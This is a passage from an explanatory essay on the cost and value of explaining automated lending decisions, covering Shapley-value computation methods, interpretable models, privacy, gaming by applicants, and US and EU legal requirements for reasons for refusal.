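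One test of WOODELF used a model with 100 trees and 127 inputs, and explained nearly 3 million records against a population of 4.9 million. A method from 2020 would have compared each record with each member of the population, about 15 trillion pairs, and taken an estimated eight years. WOODELF took 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a graphics processor.

A total of 162 seconds works out to about 54 millionths of a second per explanation, compared with 9.30 seconds for the forest in 2016. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because WOODELF explained a model's numerical score, while Datta and colleagues explained a yes-or-no answer. The difference matters to an applicant because an input can lower her score a lot without changing the decision.

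Very deep trees are still a problem for WOODELF because the work at each leaf can triple with every extra question. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) reports a 162-fold speedup over the previous best method for trees 15 questions deep, but at 21 questions the standard SHAP software was faster. Speedups are smaller for more typical models. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) was faster than the standard program on all 12 tree ensembles tested, including some trained on the adult data, with a median speedup of 3.84. Fast programs can also accumulate rounding errors. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) therefore checks whether the scores still add up to the right total, and reports that one method's errors grew so much with depth that its speed was no advantage.

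*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows which models allow such shortcuts. With independent draws, exact scores take polynomial time for linear models, single trees and tree ensembles that output a number, so the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For neural networks, and for ensembles whose trees vote on a class, the problem is NP-hard or worse. No known method for such problems avoids exponential growth in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that any can.

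Scores based on conditional draws are even harder to compute. If the analyst takes the population from a dataset, computing them exactly is NP-hard even for a single decision tree. A lender that wants to know which inputs its system used therefore has a practical reason to choose independent draws, in addition to the reasons Janzing and colleagues gave.

Even models that people can read can be hard to explain. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies models that apply a separate function to each input and add up the results. When each input has a short list of possible values, computing exact Shapley values for the total takes polynomial time, but computing them for a yes-or-no decision based on the total is as hard as the hardest counting problems. If the model awards points rounded to whole numbers instead of long decimals, computing the decision's Shapley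 values also becomes manageable. But even for additive models, proving that an input such as a postcode never affects any decision is hard in the worst case.

### Bounds for neural networks

A problem that is hard in the worst case may still be solvable for a particular network. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) calculates a lower and an upper bound for each Shapley value and brings them closer together until they meet or are close enough.

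Suppose a lender's network estimates an applicant's chance of repaying, and the analyst wants the Shapley value of her debts. The program divides the subsets of her other inputs into those that keep her missed payment and those that replace it. For each half, it passes ranges of values through the network, instead of single values, to find limits on how much her debts could change the output. If they lower it by 0.3 to 0.5 in one half and by 0.1 to 0.3 in the other, their Shapley value is between −0.4 and −0.2, because the two halves have equal weight. The program then divides the halves again, starting where the limits are furthest apart. When the network behaves like a simple weighted sum within a group of subsets, the upper and lower limits for that group are equal without further division, so the program doesn't have to examine those subsets one by one.

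On the German credit data, listing every subset took 9 seconds and Verified SHAP took 20. But the program that lists every subset ran out of memory on datasets with more than about 20 inputs. Verified SHAP found exact values for up to 25 inputs, or about 34 million subsets, in a median of 316 seconds. With 60 inputs, it took 13 seconds to narrow the limits on each score to their midpoint plus or minus 10% of the network's output. If the output is 0.8, an input with a midpoint of 0.05 could then have a true score anywhere from −0.03 to 0.13, so a lender writing to the applicant couldn't say whether that input helped. Verified SHAP failed to reach that precision on three datasets with fewer than 60 inputs.

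The number of inputs doesn't reliably predict how hard an explanation is to compute. Boetius and colleagues also explained a network that classifies handwritten digits, dividing the image into 64 patches. Finding exact values took only 34 seconds because many combinations of patches gave the same output.

KernelSHAP, a popular program, estimates Shapley values from a sample of subsets. A single estimate was much faster than Verified SHAP, but didn't show how wrong it might be. Repeating the estimate 100 times to find out took 346 seconds on a dataset about mushrooms, while Verified SHAP found the exact answer in 25 seconds.

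At 20 seconds each, a million exact explanations would still take about 231 days on one graphics processor. For now, the method is more useful for checking a faster explainer on a few hundred applicants than for writing every letter. Boetius and colleagues used it this way and found that a newer estimator, LeverageSHAP, was more accurate than KernelSHAP. A third estimator, TreeMSR, did well on some datasets and badly on others.

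### Trained shortcuts and language models

A lender that needs explanations immediately can train another neural network to produce them. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes one such method, FastSHAP. For random subsets of the inputs, the training program compares the sum of the network's scores with the change in the decision system's output, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Training does not require the true Shapley values. Once trained, the network explains an application in a single run, which according to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) is fast enough for risk systems that must respond within milliseconds.

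To get this speed, the lender must first train the network, then retrain it whenever the decision system changes. It also gives up the error bound that comes with sampling. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which presents a similar shortcut for models of physical systems, concedes that few people outside industry need enough explanations of an unchanging model to justify the training. A large lender might, but a regulator who wants to examine 500 decisions would do better to sample.

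An appendix to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes problems with training FastSHAP to explain a text classifier built on BERT, a small language model from 2018. The researchers had to keep two language models in memory at once, which left room for only 32 altered versions of each text. Training was unstable and took three days on one A100 graphics processor. They wrote that the result could only imitate an estimate from 32 samples, which they considered unreliable. If ordinary sampling took ten seconds per text on the same machine, the lender could have explained about 26,000 texts in those three days.

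Larger language models take more computation per run, and a text has many more inputs than a loan form. If every word counts as an input, a 500-word letter has 2⁵⁰⁰ subsets. The lender can reduce the work by treating whole documents as inputs. If an assistant reads five documents before recommending a refusal, the lender can run it on all 32 combinations of them and calculate each document's exact Shapley value. The values could show that the bank statement mattered most, but not which line in the statement was responsible.

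### Design and delay

*Identifying the "Right" Level of Explanation in a Given Situation* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) lists seven costs: the work of designing an explanation, lost accuracy, the storage of decision logs, the exposure of trade secrets, gaming by users, the precedents that explanations set, and delay in bringing a product to market. The list does not include computing time, and the paper gives no figures for any of the seven.

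Design is expensive because an explanation that suits one use rarely suits another. The laws that Beaudouin and colleagues cite set very different requirements. US banks must give the principal reasons for refusing a loan. A French government body must tell a person how far an algorithm contributed to a decision, what data it used and where they came from, how it weighted each parameter in that person's case and what operations it performed. Online marketplaces in the European Union must describe the main parameters that determine their rankings. A software company that sold the same model to a bank, a French ministry and a marketplace would have to design and test three kinds of explanation.

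This work can delay a launch, and Beaudouin and colleagues warn that legally requiring it may slow innovation. But understanding a model can also save time. Rudin describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. The algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained much more from interpreting the results, which revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about how people had recorded them. A lender that finds such a fault before launch may avoid a much longer delay afterwards.

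### Whether readable models are less accurate

Adding an explainer doesn't make a decision system less accurate, because the system stays the same. Accuracy may fall only if the lender replaces a complex model with one that people can read, or restricts the model to make it easier to explain. Beaudouin and colleagues count any loss of performance as a cost, though they expect the loss to shrink as designers build explanations into models from the start.

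Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. She points out that a well-known chart of the supposed trade-off, published by the US defence research agency DARPA, isn't based on any data. She limits her claim to structured data with meaningful inputs, such as the entries on a loan form. When such data has been carefully prepared, she says, logistic regression or a short list of rules often does about as well as a neural network or a large forest of decision trees.

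Her main example is COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. A three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes predicted rearrest equally well. The simpler model also gives clerks fewer chances to enter data incorrectly. If they mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake.

This is good evidence against using COMPAS, but weaker evidence about other decisions. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) cites a study by Dressel and Farid which found that a tool for predicting reoffending was no more accurate than people without expertise. If rearrest is hard to predict from the available data, a complex model can find little that three rules would miss. A complex model might find more when predicting loan repayment.

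Vidal and Ferry offer a more general reason to expect good readable models. Often, many models predict almost equally well while relying on different inputs, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. A lender can then choose the simplest of them without losing much accuracy. But the effect doesn't guarantee that any of the good models is simple enough to read, and finding the simplest can take a lot of computation. Even for a linear model, choosing the best small set of inputs is NP-hard, although Vidal and Ferry report that a recent method running on graphics processors can handle problems with up to 100,000 inputs.

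The strongest case for an accuracy gap comes from images, where Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains. She thinks designers can make some of these models partly interpretable without losing accuracy. Still, a lender that reads photographs of payslips would probably not replace its neural network with a short list of rules. Rudin says she has never encountered a high-stakes problem that required a black box, despite having worked on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance. Her experience is broad, but it is one researcher's, and she allows that such problems may exist.

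A lender can train a readable model and a complex one on the same past loans, then compare their accuracy on loans that weren't used to train either. It doesn't have to settle whether complex models are more accurate in general. Even a small difference could matter, since one percentage point of accuracy is 10,000 decisions in a million. If the readable model is less accurate, the lender should compare the extra errors with the mistakes it could catch by reading the model.

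### Records and privacy

To explain a decision later, a lender must keep the applicant's data, the result and a working copy of the model that produced it. Beaudouin and colleagues expect these logs to be among the largest costs of explaining individual decisions. Storing a loan form with 20 entries costs very little, but a self-driving car that had to keep its camera images would need far more space. The logs also conflict with privacy rules that generally require firms to delete such records as soon as possible. QII needs other people's records as well, so a lender that deletes some of them may no longer be able to reproduce the scores it sent.

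An explanation can also reveal something about the people in those records. Suppose a lender calculates influence from 1,000 past applicants, of whom 700 have never missed a payment. The missed payment's influence on our applicant's refusal is then exactly 0.700. Anyone who knew the other 999 records, 699 of which show no missed payments, could work out that the last person had never missed one either.

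Datta and colleagues prevent this by adding random noise to the scores. They use differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect what the lender publishes. Changing one record in this example moves the score by at most 1/1,000, so noise with a typical size of about 0.001 is enough to ensure that the change makes any published result at most 2.7 times as likely. Noise this small would hardly affect the applicant's explanation.

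Gaps between groups need more noise, because one person can make a large difference to a small group's average. Datta and colleagues treated a score as useless if the noise exceeded 0.005, and calculated how often this would happen for each racial group in the adult data. Their figures appear to be too low. According to their own analysis, the noise should have a scale of 2/m, where m is the number of people in the group or outside it, whichever is smaller. They use Laplace noise, which at that scale exceeds 0.005 with probability exp(−0.005m/2). The last column shows this probability for each group.

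| Group, as named in the data | People | Noise too large, as reported | Noise too large, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 27,816 | Almost never | 0.0007% |
| Black | 3,124 | Almost never | 0.04% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1,039 | 0.006% | 7% |
| American Indian or Eskimo | 311 | 8% | 46% |
| Other | 271 | 13% | 51% |

On either calculation, the method works well for large groups and poorly for the smallest ones, whose members may most need an audit. An auditor could still detect a strong influence on a small group's results, but would often miss an influence of 0.01. Marital status, for example, changed the gap between the sexes by 0.09, and even for the group of 271, noise would exceed 0.05 only about once in 900 times.

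Sampling gives some privacy as well as saving time, since a small sample leaves out most people's records. If the program uses a random 5% of the records, one record can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely, instead of 2.7 times. The experiments would have gained little from this, because their 37,000 samples outnumbered the people in the adult data. The protection also weakens with each score that the lender calculates from the same records and publishes, so noise that is adequate for one letter may not be adequate for a million.

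Some explanations disclose records without the recipient having to calculate anything. Vidal and Ferry include explanations among the things that can expose private data. One common type explains a decision by pointing to similar cases. If a lender told an applicant that she resembled a particular borrower who had defaulted, and described him, it would be giving her part of its training data.

### Copying and gaming the system

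Explanations can reveal the model as well as the data. Take the lender that bases its score only on income and debt. It refused an applicant with an income of $40,000 and debts of $15,000. Suppose it tells her that she would have got the loan with $7,500 more income or $5,000 less debt.

These two changes give two points on the line between approval and refusal: an income of $47,500 with debts of $15,000, and an income of $40,000 with debts of $10,000. A competitor who knows that the rule is linear can draw the line through them and predict every decision the lender will make. Without the single letter that explains the decision, he could find each point by submitting altered applications and halving the range each time. Locating a point to the nearest $100 within a range of $100,000 would take about ten applications, so he would need about 20 for both.

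One letter would reveal far less about a model with hundreds of interacting inputs. But explanations could still let a competitor use fewer queries, as they did for the auditor in *XAudit*. A lender that gives several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, therefore helps both the applicant and anyone trying to copy its model.

How much the lender loses depends on what the secret is worth. Rudin argues that companies that charge for each prediction could lose their profits if customers used a readable model instead. Nobody would pay the makers of COMPAS for three short rules. In that case, secrecy protects the company's income without giving the public more accurate predictions. Beaudouin and colleagues note that trade secrets can have constitutional protection, so a court may still have to consider the company's loss.

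An applicant can also use an explanation to game the system. Suppose the applicant to the points-based lender learned that her missed payment counts only when her debts exceed $5,000. She could borrow $5,000 from a relative, pay off part of her recorded debt, get the loan and use it to repay the relative. Her score would rise by 11 points, but she would owe as much as before. If she paid off the debt from her savings instead, the explanation would have helped her become a safer borrower.

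The risk of manipulation is greatest for inputs that people can change without changing what the lender wants to predict. Withholding the explanation would stop honest applicants as well as dishonest ones from using it, so the lender might do better to check where an applicant's repayment came from. Search engines and online marketplaces face a similar problem, since sellers may try to manipulate their rankings. Beaudouin and colleagues point out that the EU tries to balance full information against this danger by requiring a description of the main parameters rather than everything the algorithm does.

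### Explanations as precedents

An explanation can limit a lender's later decisions. If the lender writes to tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with debts of $7,000, she may spend a year paying off $3,000 and then apply again. If the lender has since raised its threshold from 25 points to 27, her 25 points will be too few and she will be refused again, even though she reduced her debts to the amount in the letter. Other applicants could also compare their letters with hers and ask why the lender had treated them differently.

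Beaudouin and colleagues count this loss of flexibility as a cost to the decision-maker. It is also part of what makes an explanation valuable to the applicant, who can rely on the explanation and object when the lender treats like cases differently. The lender can control how much flexibility it loses by stating how long its explanation will hold. If it promises to honour the terms for six months, as Wachter and colleagues' proposal would allow, it must keep applying the old rules to people who received that promise and accept some loans that its new rules would refuse.

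## Deciding when an explanation is worth requiring

A legal duty to explain every refusal would make lenders pay for computing and for most of the seven costs that Beaudouin and colleagues list. Supporters expect explanations to help applicants correct mistakes in their files, contest decisions they think unfair, or learn what to change before they apply again. They also expect explanations to help auditors find discrimination. The evidence is better for some of these benefits than for others.

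### Catching mistakes or only trusting more

Bank staff who review a model's recommendations need to know which ones to overrule. Suppose they review 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. The table gives invented results for three groups of staff.

| What the staff see | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations overruled | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recommendation alone | 64 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 74 |
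| A persuasive explanation too | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 |
| A useful explanation too | 72 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 87 |

With the persuasive explanation, staff make 80 correct decisions, six more than with the recommendation alone, but they catch fewer of the model's mistakes. They could have got the same number right by accepting every recommendation unread. The explanation would look like a success in a trial that measured only overall accuracy or how much staff said they trusted the model.

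The radiologists studied by Senoner and colleagues behaved like the third group when the system highlighted parts of the X-ray. This is good evidence that an explanation can help an expert able to check it. But Hatherley and colleagues, who cite the study, concede that others found no benefit or some harm, so a regulator can't assume explanations will help in a new setting.

The experiment in which students noticed that a classifier was recognising wolves by the snow is weaker evidence. The classifier was bad by design, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would also have reduced the students' trust in a reliable model.

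Explanations do not always raise trust. Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite research by de Fine Licht suggesting that access to an explanation can lower observers' trust in some decisions. Losing trust in a bad decision is a benefit, so a change in trust means little unless we know whether the decision was right. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also cite Messier and others, who found that having to explain a decision can make the decision better or worse.

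A lender could measure the benefit to refused applicants by sending explanations to a random half of them, then comparing how many in each half find a real error and how many later get a loan and repay it. Applicants in both halves would still miss some errors. A faithful explanation can reveal a false entry in an applicant's file, but if every entry is correct and the system predicted wrongly, she will find nothing to correct.

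The Austrian customer's case shows that an explanation can help someone contest a decision, but that the process can be slow. According to the full judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), the firm sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing and said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. Yet its actual profiling had rated her unable to pay €10 a month. The mismatch gave the Austrian court clear grounds to doubt what the firm had told her. An Austrian court had ruled in October 2019 that the firm owed her a better account, but more than five years later judges were still deciding what that account had to contain.

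### Three conditions for demanding an explanation

Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that explanations take time away from other work. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to another doctor might make fewer mistakes, but would see fewer patients. That is why new doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues but experienced doctors usually don't.

They find that people generally think an explanation is owed when three conditions hold. The first is that the decision affects someone other than the person who made it. An investor who loses his own money doesn't have to explain his strategy to anyone, but a client whose money he loses may be entitled to an explanation. The second is that knowing about an error would be useful, because someone could then compensate the victim or make a better decision next time. A casino that loses to a roulette player, for example, can't claim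 compensation from him or learn anything from his reasons.

Finally, there must be some reason to suspect an error. The inputs may look wrong, as when a surgeon postpones an operation because of the phase of the moon, or a lender refuses a loan without checking the applicant's credit report. The outcome may be odd, as when two apparently identical people get different decisions. Or the decision-maker may have an incentive to act badly, which is why society may want company directors to explain decisions that look proper. These are matters of degree, so less suspicion is enough if the harm is serious and easy to put right.

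The refused loan applicant easily meets two of the conditions, because the refusal affects her and she could correct her file or apply again. The condition of suspicion is harder for her to meet. A refusal caused by a false entry looks exactly like a correct one, so she would often have no reason to ask for an explanation until she had seen it.

One solution is to require explanations when there is reason to suspect the system as a whole, instead of the single decision. US discrimination law already does something similar. In employment and housing, for example, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one race or gender can be enough to require the decision-maker to explain it, even without evidence of intent. Under this approach, a lender that found many wrong refusals in spot checks would have to give an explanation to everyone it had refused, including people with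 no particular grounds for complaint.

### Planning the explanation in advance

A doctor who gave no reasons for a diagnosis can still give them if the patient sues. People's accounts of their own reasons are often inaccurate, but a court can decide whether to ask for them after it knows what went wrong. The designers of an AI system must decide beforehand whether explanations will be needed, because nobody can reconstruct a decision later if they don't store the inputs and keep the model.

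They must also guess what people will ask. Suppose an applicant claims that a lender's system discriminates by age, but the lender has never recorded applicants' ages. Without that data, an explainer can't identify which inputs act as proxies for age. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that the two sides could agree on a substitute measure, or that a court could draw an inference against the lender, as courts sometimes do when a party should have kept better records.

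Software also has the advantage that it can store every step exactly and repeat a decision on request. The law excuses juries from explaining their verdicts partly because public scrutiny might push jurors towards popular but legally incorrect decisions, but this reason doesn't apply to a credit model, which isn't subject to social pressure.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues conclude that, for now, an AI system should be able to explain a decision wherever the law would require a person to. Firms then couldn't avoid accountability by handing decisions to software, and they wouldn't have to pay for explanations that nobody is entitled to. Preparing the required explanations would still burden small firms most, because they have fewer decisions to spread the cost over.

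### An invented sum

In an invented example, 2% of a lender's refusals are wrong, and each wrong refusal costs the applicant $1,000. If explanations expose a quarter of the wrong refusals and the lender corrects them, the average gain is 0.02 × 0.25 × $1,000 = $5 per refusal.

Each explanation costs $1 to compute. Some explanations mislead people, who may pay off the wrong debt or give up a good appeal, and this harm averages $2 per explanation. Designing the explainer and setting up the records costs $200,000, or $2 per refusal. The net benefit per refusal is $5 − $1 − $2 − $2 = $0.

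In general, the net benefit of one explanation is

e × d × L − c − m − F/n

where e is the share of refusals that are wrong, d is the share of those that explanations expose, L is the loss from a wrong refusal, c is the computing cost, m is the harm from misleading explanations, F is the set-up cost and n is the number of explanations. Faithfulness enters twice, since a more faithful explainer exposes more errors and misleads fewer people.

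| Case | Gain | Computing | Misleading | Set-up | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $5 | $1 | $2 | $2 | $0 |
| 4% of refusals wrong | $10 | $1 | $2 | $2 | +$5 |
| 1% of refusals wrong | $2.50 | $1 | $2 | $2 | −$2.50 |
| More faithful: exposes 40% | $8 | $1 | $1 | $2 | +$4 |
| Less faithful: exposes 10% | $2 | $1 | $4 | $2 | −$5 |
| Only 5,000 people ask, 2% wrongly refused | $5 | $1 | $2 | $40 | −$38 |
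| Only 5,000 people ask, 20% wrongly refused | $50 | $1 | $2 | $40 | +$7 |

Explaining decisions only on request reduces just the computing cost and the harm from misleading letters. The set-up cost stays the same and is spread over fewer people. With 5,000 requests, the scheme breaks even only if at least 17.2% of the people who ask have been wrongly refused. That could happen if people mostly ask when they have grounds for suspicion, so the condition that Doshi-Velez and colleagues set has an economic use as well as a moral one.

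Once the lender has spent the $200,000, answering another request costs only $3, counting both computing and possible harm. Answering is then worthwhile for anyone whose chance of having been wrongly refused exceeds 1.2%. Deciding whether to spend the $200,000 is harder, because that decision comes before the system goes into use, when nobody knows how many people will ask.

Explanations mostly benefit people other than those who pay for them. In the original case, the lender spends $3 on each refusal, and the applicants gain $5 less $2 of harm. A lender that considered only its own finances would not explain refusals, even if the net benefit were well above zero, unless wrong refusals lost it enough interest on good loans. This is a reason to require explanations by law, but only where the net benefit is positive.

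The calculation also assumes that exposing one error corrects only one decision. Suppose a fault in the lender's software caused 400 of the 2,000 wrong refusals, and one applicant's explanation exposed it. If the lender then reviewed all 400 cases, that explanation would save applicants $400,000, twice the cost of setting up the scheme. To get this benefit, a regulator would have to require lenders to check whether each error they find affected other applicants.

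### Statistics and guarantees instead

Outcome statistics can reveal faults that no single explanation would. Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite a loan system that approves more men than women when other factors are equal. Statistics can also justify using a system that nobody can explain, such as an automatic landing system with fewer incidents than human pilots. They work best where people agree on what counts as a bad outcome and can tolerate waiting for some to happen.

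A lender also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a few hundred of them, chosen at random, and counting how many repay. The losses might be considerable, but the lender would get a real estimate of the error rate to replace the invented one in the sum above. It still couldn't tell a particular applicant whether her refusal was a mistake.

Where a formal guarantee is possible, it is stronger than statistics or an explanation. People trust encryption because mathematicians have proved some of its properties, and they trust a lottery because it follows a fixed procedure. A lender might prove that the postcode never affects a decision, which is easy for the points-based system but can be very hard for larger systems. But nobody can completely and formally define a good borrower, so no proof could establish that every refusal was right.

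Explanations are most useful when people can't fully specify the problem and the inputs may be wrong. Neither the lender's statistics nor a proof about postcodes would help an applicant find a false debt on her record. Even so, Doshi-Velez and colleagues would sometimes accept a system that makes fewer errors and explains less, provided someone checks that its errors don't fall on protected groups. They also warn that a person using the system may reject its best answer for a worse one that is easier to defend.

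### The case against requiring explanations

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, oppose the growing consensus that AI must be explainable. They argue that the law should require explanations only if they can guide people's actions, reveal the actual reasons for a decision and support judgements such as blame. They describe second algorithms that generate explanations as "insincere-by-design" and argue that these explanations often do none of those things, because the algorithms produce them after the decision and other explanations could fit it too.

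The points-based lender's decision has more than one correct explanation. The refused applicant could have got her loan with $3,000 less debt, $3,000 more income or a clean payment record, and none of these alone determines what she should do. This lack of uniqueness seems a weak objection to counterfactual explanations, since knowing three ways to get the loan gives her more guidance than knowing one. It is a stronger objection to influence scores, which people may read as advice although they don't show what change would be enough.

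The demand for actual reasons has a parallel in US administrative law. Babic and Cohen cite the Supreme Court's 1943 decision in *SEC v. Chenery*, under which a court may uphold an agency's action only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted, not on good reasons a lawyer thinks of afterwards. A letter from a text generator trained on loan officers' old letters would fail this test, and so would a surrogate that reaches the system's answers by a different method.

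If an investigator instead reruns the system with only the recorded race changed and the refusal becomes an approval, she has found something that was already true of the system when it made the decision, no matter when she runs the test. She hasn't found a motive, which Babic and Cohen consider important because people normally judge a decision-maker partly by why he acted. A clerk who misreads a form deserves less blame than one who dislikes the applicant. But an applicant can blame the lender for giving the system her race, or for ignoring complaints about it, and the test result is evidence for that whether or not software can be blamed.

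Babic and Cohen instead want organizations to consider models that people can read, such as linear regressions and shallow decision trees. They expect these models to be less accurate in some cases, including some in medicine, whereas Rudin thinks the loss of accuracy is usually a myth. Babic and Cohen want legislators to choose openly between accuracy and readability, because requiring explanations of unreadable models lets everyone pretend that no choice is needed. This is a fair criticism of any law that accepts an explanation without testing it.

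### Regulating lenders through an explainer

A regulator may do better to judge a lender's complex model by a short summary than to ban such models or trust the lender. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) studies a lender that wants accurate predictions and a regulator that also wants something else, such as equal approval rates. The lender's model is too complex for the regulator to read. The regulator sees only a summary, made up of the weights that best reproduce the model's predictions from a few chosen inputs, and can forbid a model if it dislikes the summary.

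Under their assumptions, the lender ends up using

f(x) = xₛ·β + r(x)

Here xₛ denotes the inputs in the summary, β the weights the regulator demands for them, and r(x) everything else in the model that the lender would have chosen for itself. The lender complies with the regulator on the inputs in the summary and does as it likes with the rest of the model, so the choice of those inputs is crucial.

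Suppose a regulator worries about losses in a recession, and one of the lender's inputs is whether an applicant has a credit line secured on her house. In normal times, having one raises the chance of repayment by 4 percentage points. In a recession, which happens one year in ten, it lowers the chance by 10. On average it adds 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6 points, so the lender counts it in the applicant's favour, while the regulator would rather deduct 10 points. The regulator can insist on that deduction if the summary covers credit lines, but not if it covers only past defaults.

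Most explainers are designed to summarize as much of a model's average behaviour as possible. Blattner and colleagues prove that this is generally inefficient for a regulator, who should focus the summary on the inputs where the lender's interests and the public's are most likely to differ. They also show that banning complex models can be best only if the regulator's ideal rule is easier to put in simple terms than the disagreement between regulator and lender. This normally requires either a very large disagreement or a simple model that loses little accuracy.

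They tested the idea on credit bureau data. The lender's model was a large set of decision trees with more than 500 inputs, trained on data from over 200,000 borrowers. The table gives the difference in approval rates between non-minority and minority applicants. The simple model's figure is calculated from the reported reduction of 1.0 point.

| What the regulator allows | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) |
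|---|---|
| Any model | 4.5 |
| Only a simple linear model with a few inputs | 3.5 |
| A complex model with a general summary | 0.9 |
| A complex model with a summary aimed at group differences | Close to 0 |

The simple model also predicted repayment considerably worse, while the constrained complex models still predicted it well. On this evidence, a readable model was worse for both the lender and minority applicants. But the comparison is a little unfair to readable models, because a linear regression on a few inputs is among the crudest of them. Rudin's claim is about models that designers have worked hard to make both accurate and readable.

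The experiment used past data, so no real lender was trying to get round the rules. The regulator also has to know in advance which harm it is looking for and be sure that the summary describes the model the lender actually uses. A refused applicant would not get any reasons. Blattner and colleagues make a strong case for giving regulators explainers designed for a particular purpose, and lenders could also have a separate duty to write to the applicant.

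### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires US lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a circular on how this requirement applies to decisions based on complex algorithms. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the circular covered lenders that use AI or machine learning in any part of their credit decisions. A second circular, 2023-03, dealt with the proper use of the CFPB's sample forms for refusal letters.

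The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but adds that the agency will not prioritize enforcement against firms that depart from the guidance in the meantime. A year later, a legal database still listed the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) as withdrawn.

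US lenders no longer have the CFPB's guidance on how to explain a complex model, but they must still give reasons for refusing credit, because the guidance only interpreted Regulation B. The CFPB has since amended the regulation, effective July 21, 2026, but none of the three main changes described in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concerns the reasons for a refusal.

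One of the three changes removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that harmed a protected group. Statistics on approval rates, which are an alternative to explanation, will therefore count for less under this law. The consumer-law organization NCLC (2026) reports a lawsuit in the federal court for the District of Columbia that seeks to overturn the rule. Lenders can still be liable for such effects under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq (2026), which advises them to concentrate on disparate treatment and discrimination by proxy. Finding either requires looking at what the model uses, so the change may make explainers more important to US lenders and their critics.

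A second algorithm could supply the principal reasons if it names inputs the system used. An explainer that queries the system directly can do this. A surrogate might name an input the system never received, and a language model might make one up.

The choice of explainer can also determine which reason comes first. For the refused applicant, redrawing one input at a time ranked the missed payment above her debts, while Shapley values calculated by comparing her with one other person reversed that order. A lender should choose its method and its comparison before it sees the application, or it could pick whichever reason was more convenient. Since the duty is only to give reasons, a letter could satisfy it without mentioning that $3,000 less debt would have been enough for approval.

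### What European law requires

EU data protection law goes further. The Court of Justice of the European Union requires a firm to explain the procedure it actually used to make an automated decision, so that the person affected can express her view of the decision and contest it.

A counterfactual explanation comes close to what the court described. According to the CJEU's press release, it could be appropriate to tell someone to what extent different data would have changed the result. This alone would probably not be enough, because the person must also be able to understand which of their data the firm used and how. The points-based lender might tell an applicant that it considered her income, debts and payment record but not her postcode, that a missed payment counts only when debts exceed $5,000, and that she would have got the loan with debts of $7,000. An explainer with access to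 the system could find all of this. A surrogate is riskier because it describes a procedure that the lender did not apply.

The applicant also needs some way to check the letter. The Austrian court pointed out that the right would be worthless if a firm could send false information. Its expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the formula, the value it had assigned to each of the customer's details, and a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Such a list might expose other people's data or trade secrets, and in that case the authority or court has to decide what she may see. An explainer that the authority could run itself would make that task easier.

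This right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. A lender can't necessarily avoid it by buying a score from another company and making the final decision itself. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, under a 2023 judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA, producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those that assess creditworthiness, and can apply even when a human makes the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental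 rights.

It is not entirely clear when this right begins. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but that amendments adopted in June postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide that predates the amendments, places Article 86 in Chapter IX and says it applies from 2 August 2026. Since the postponement covers only part of Chapter III, the right appears to have begun on that date. But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so an applicant who relies on Article 86 before December 2027 should expect the lender to argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until those rules apply.

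A second algorithm could help identify the main elements of a decision, but it couldn't describe the system's role in the procedure. Suppose the system recommends refusing a loan and a loan officer signs the refusal. The model's inputs and outputs would be the same whether the officer studied the application for an hour or approved the recommendation without reading it. The lender would have to find out which happened from its own staff and records.
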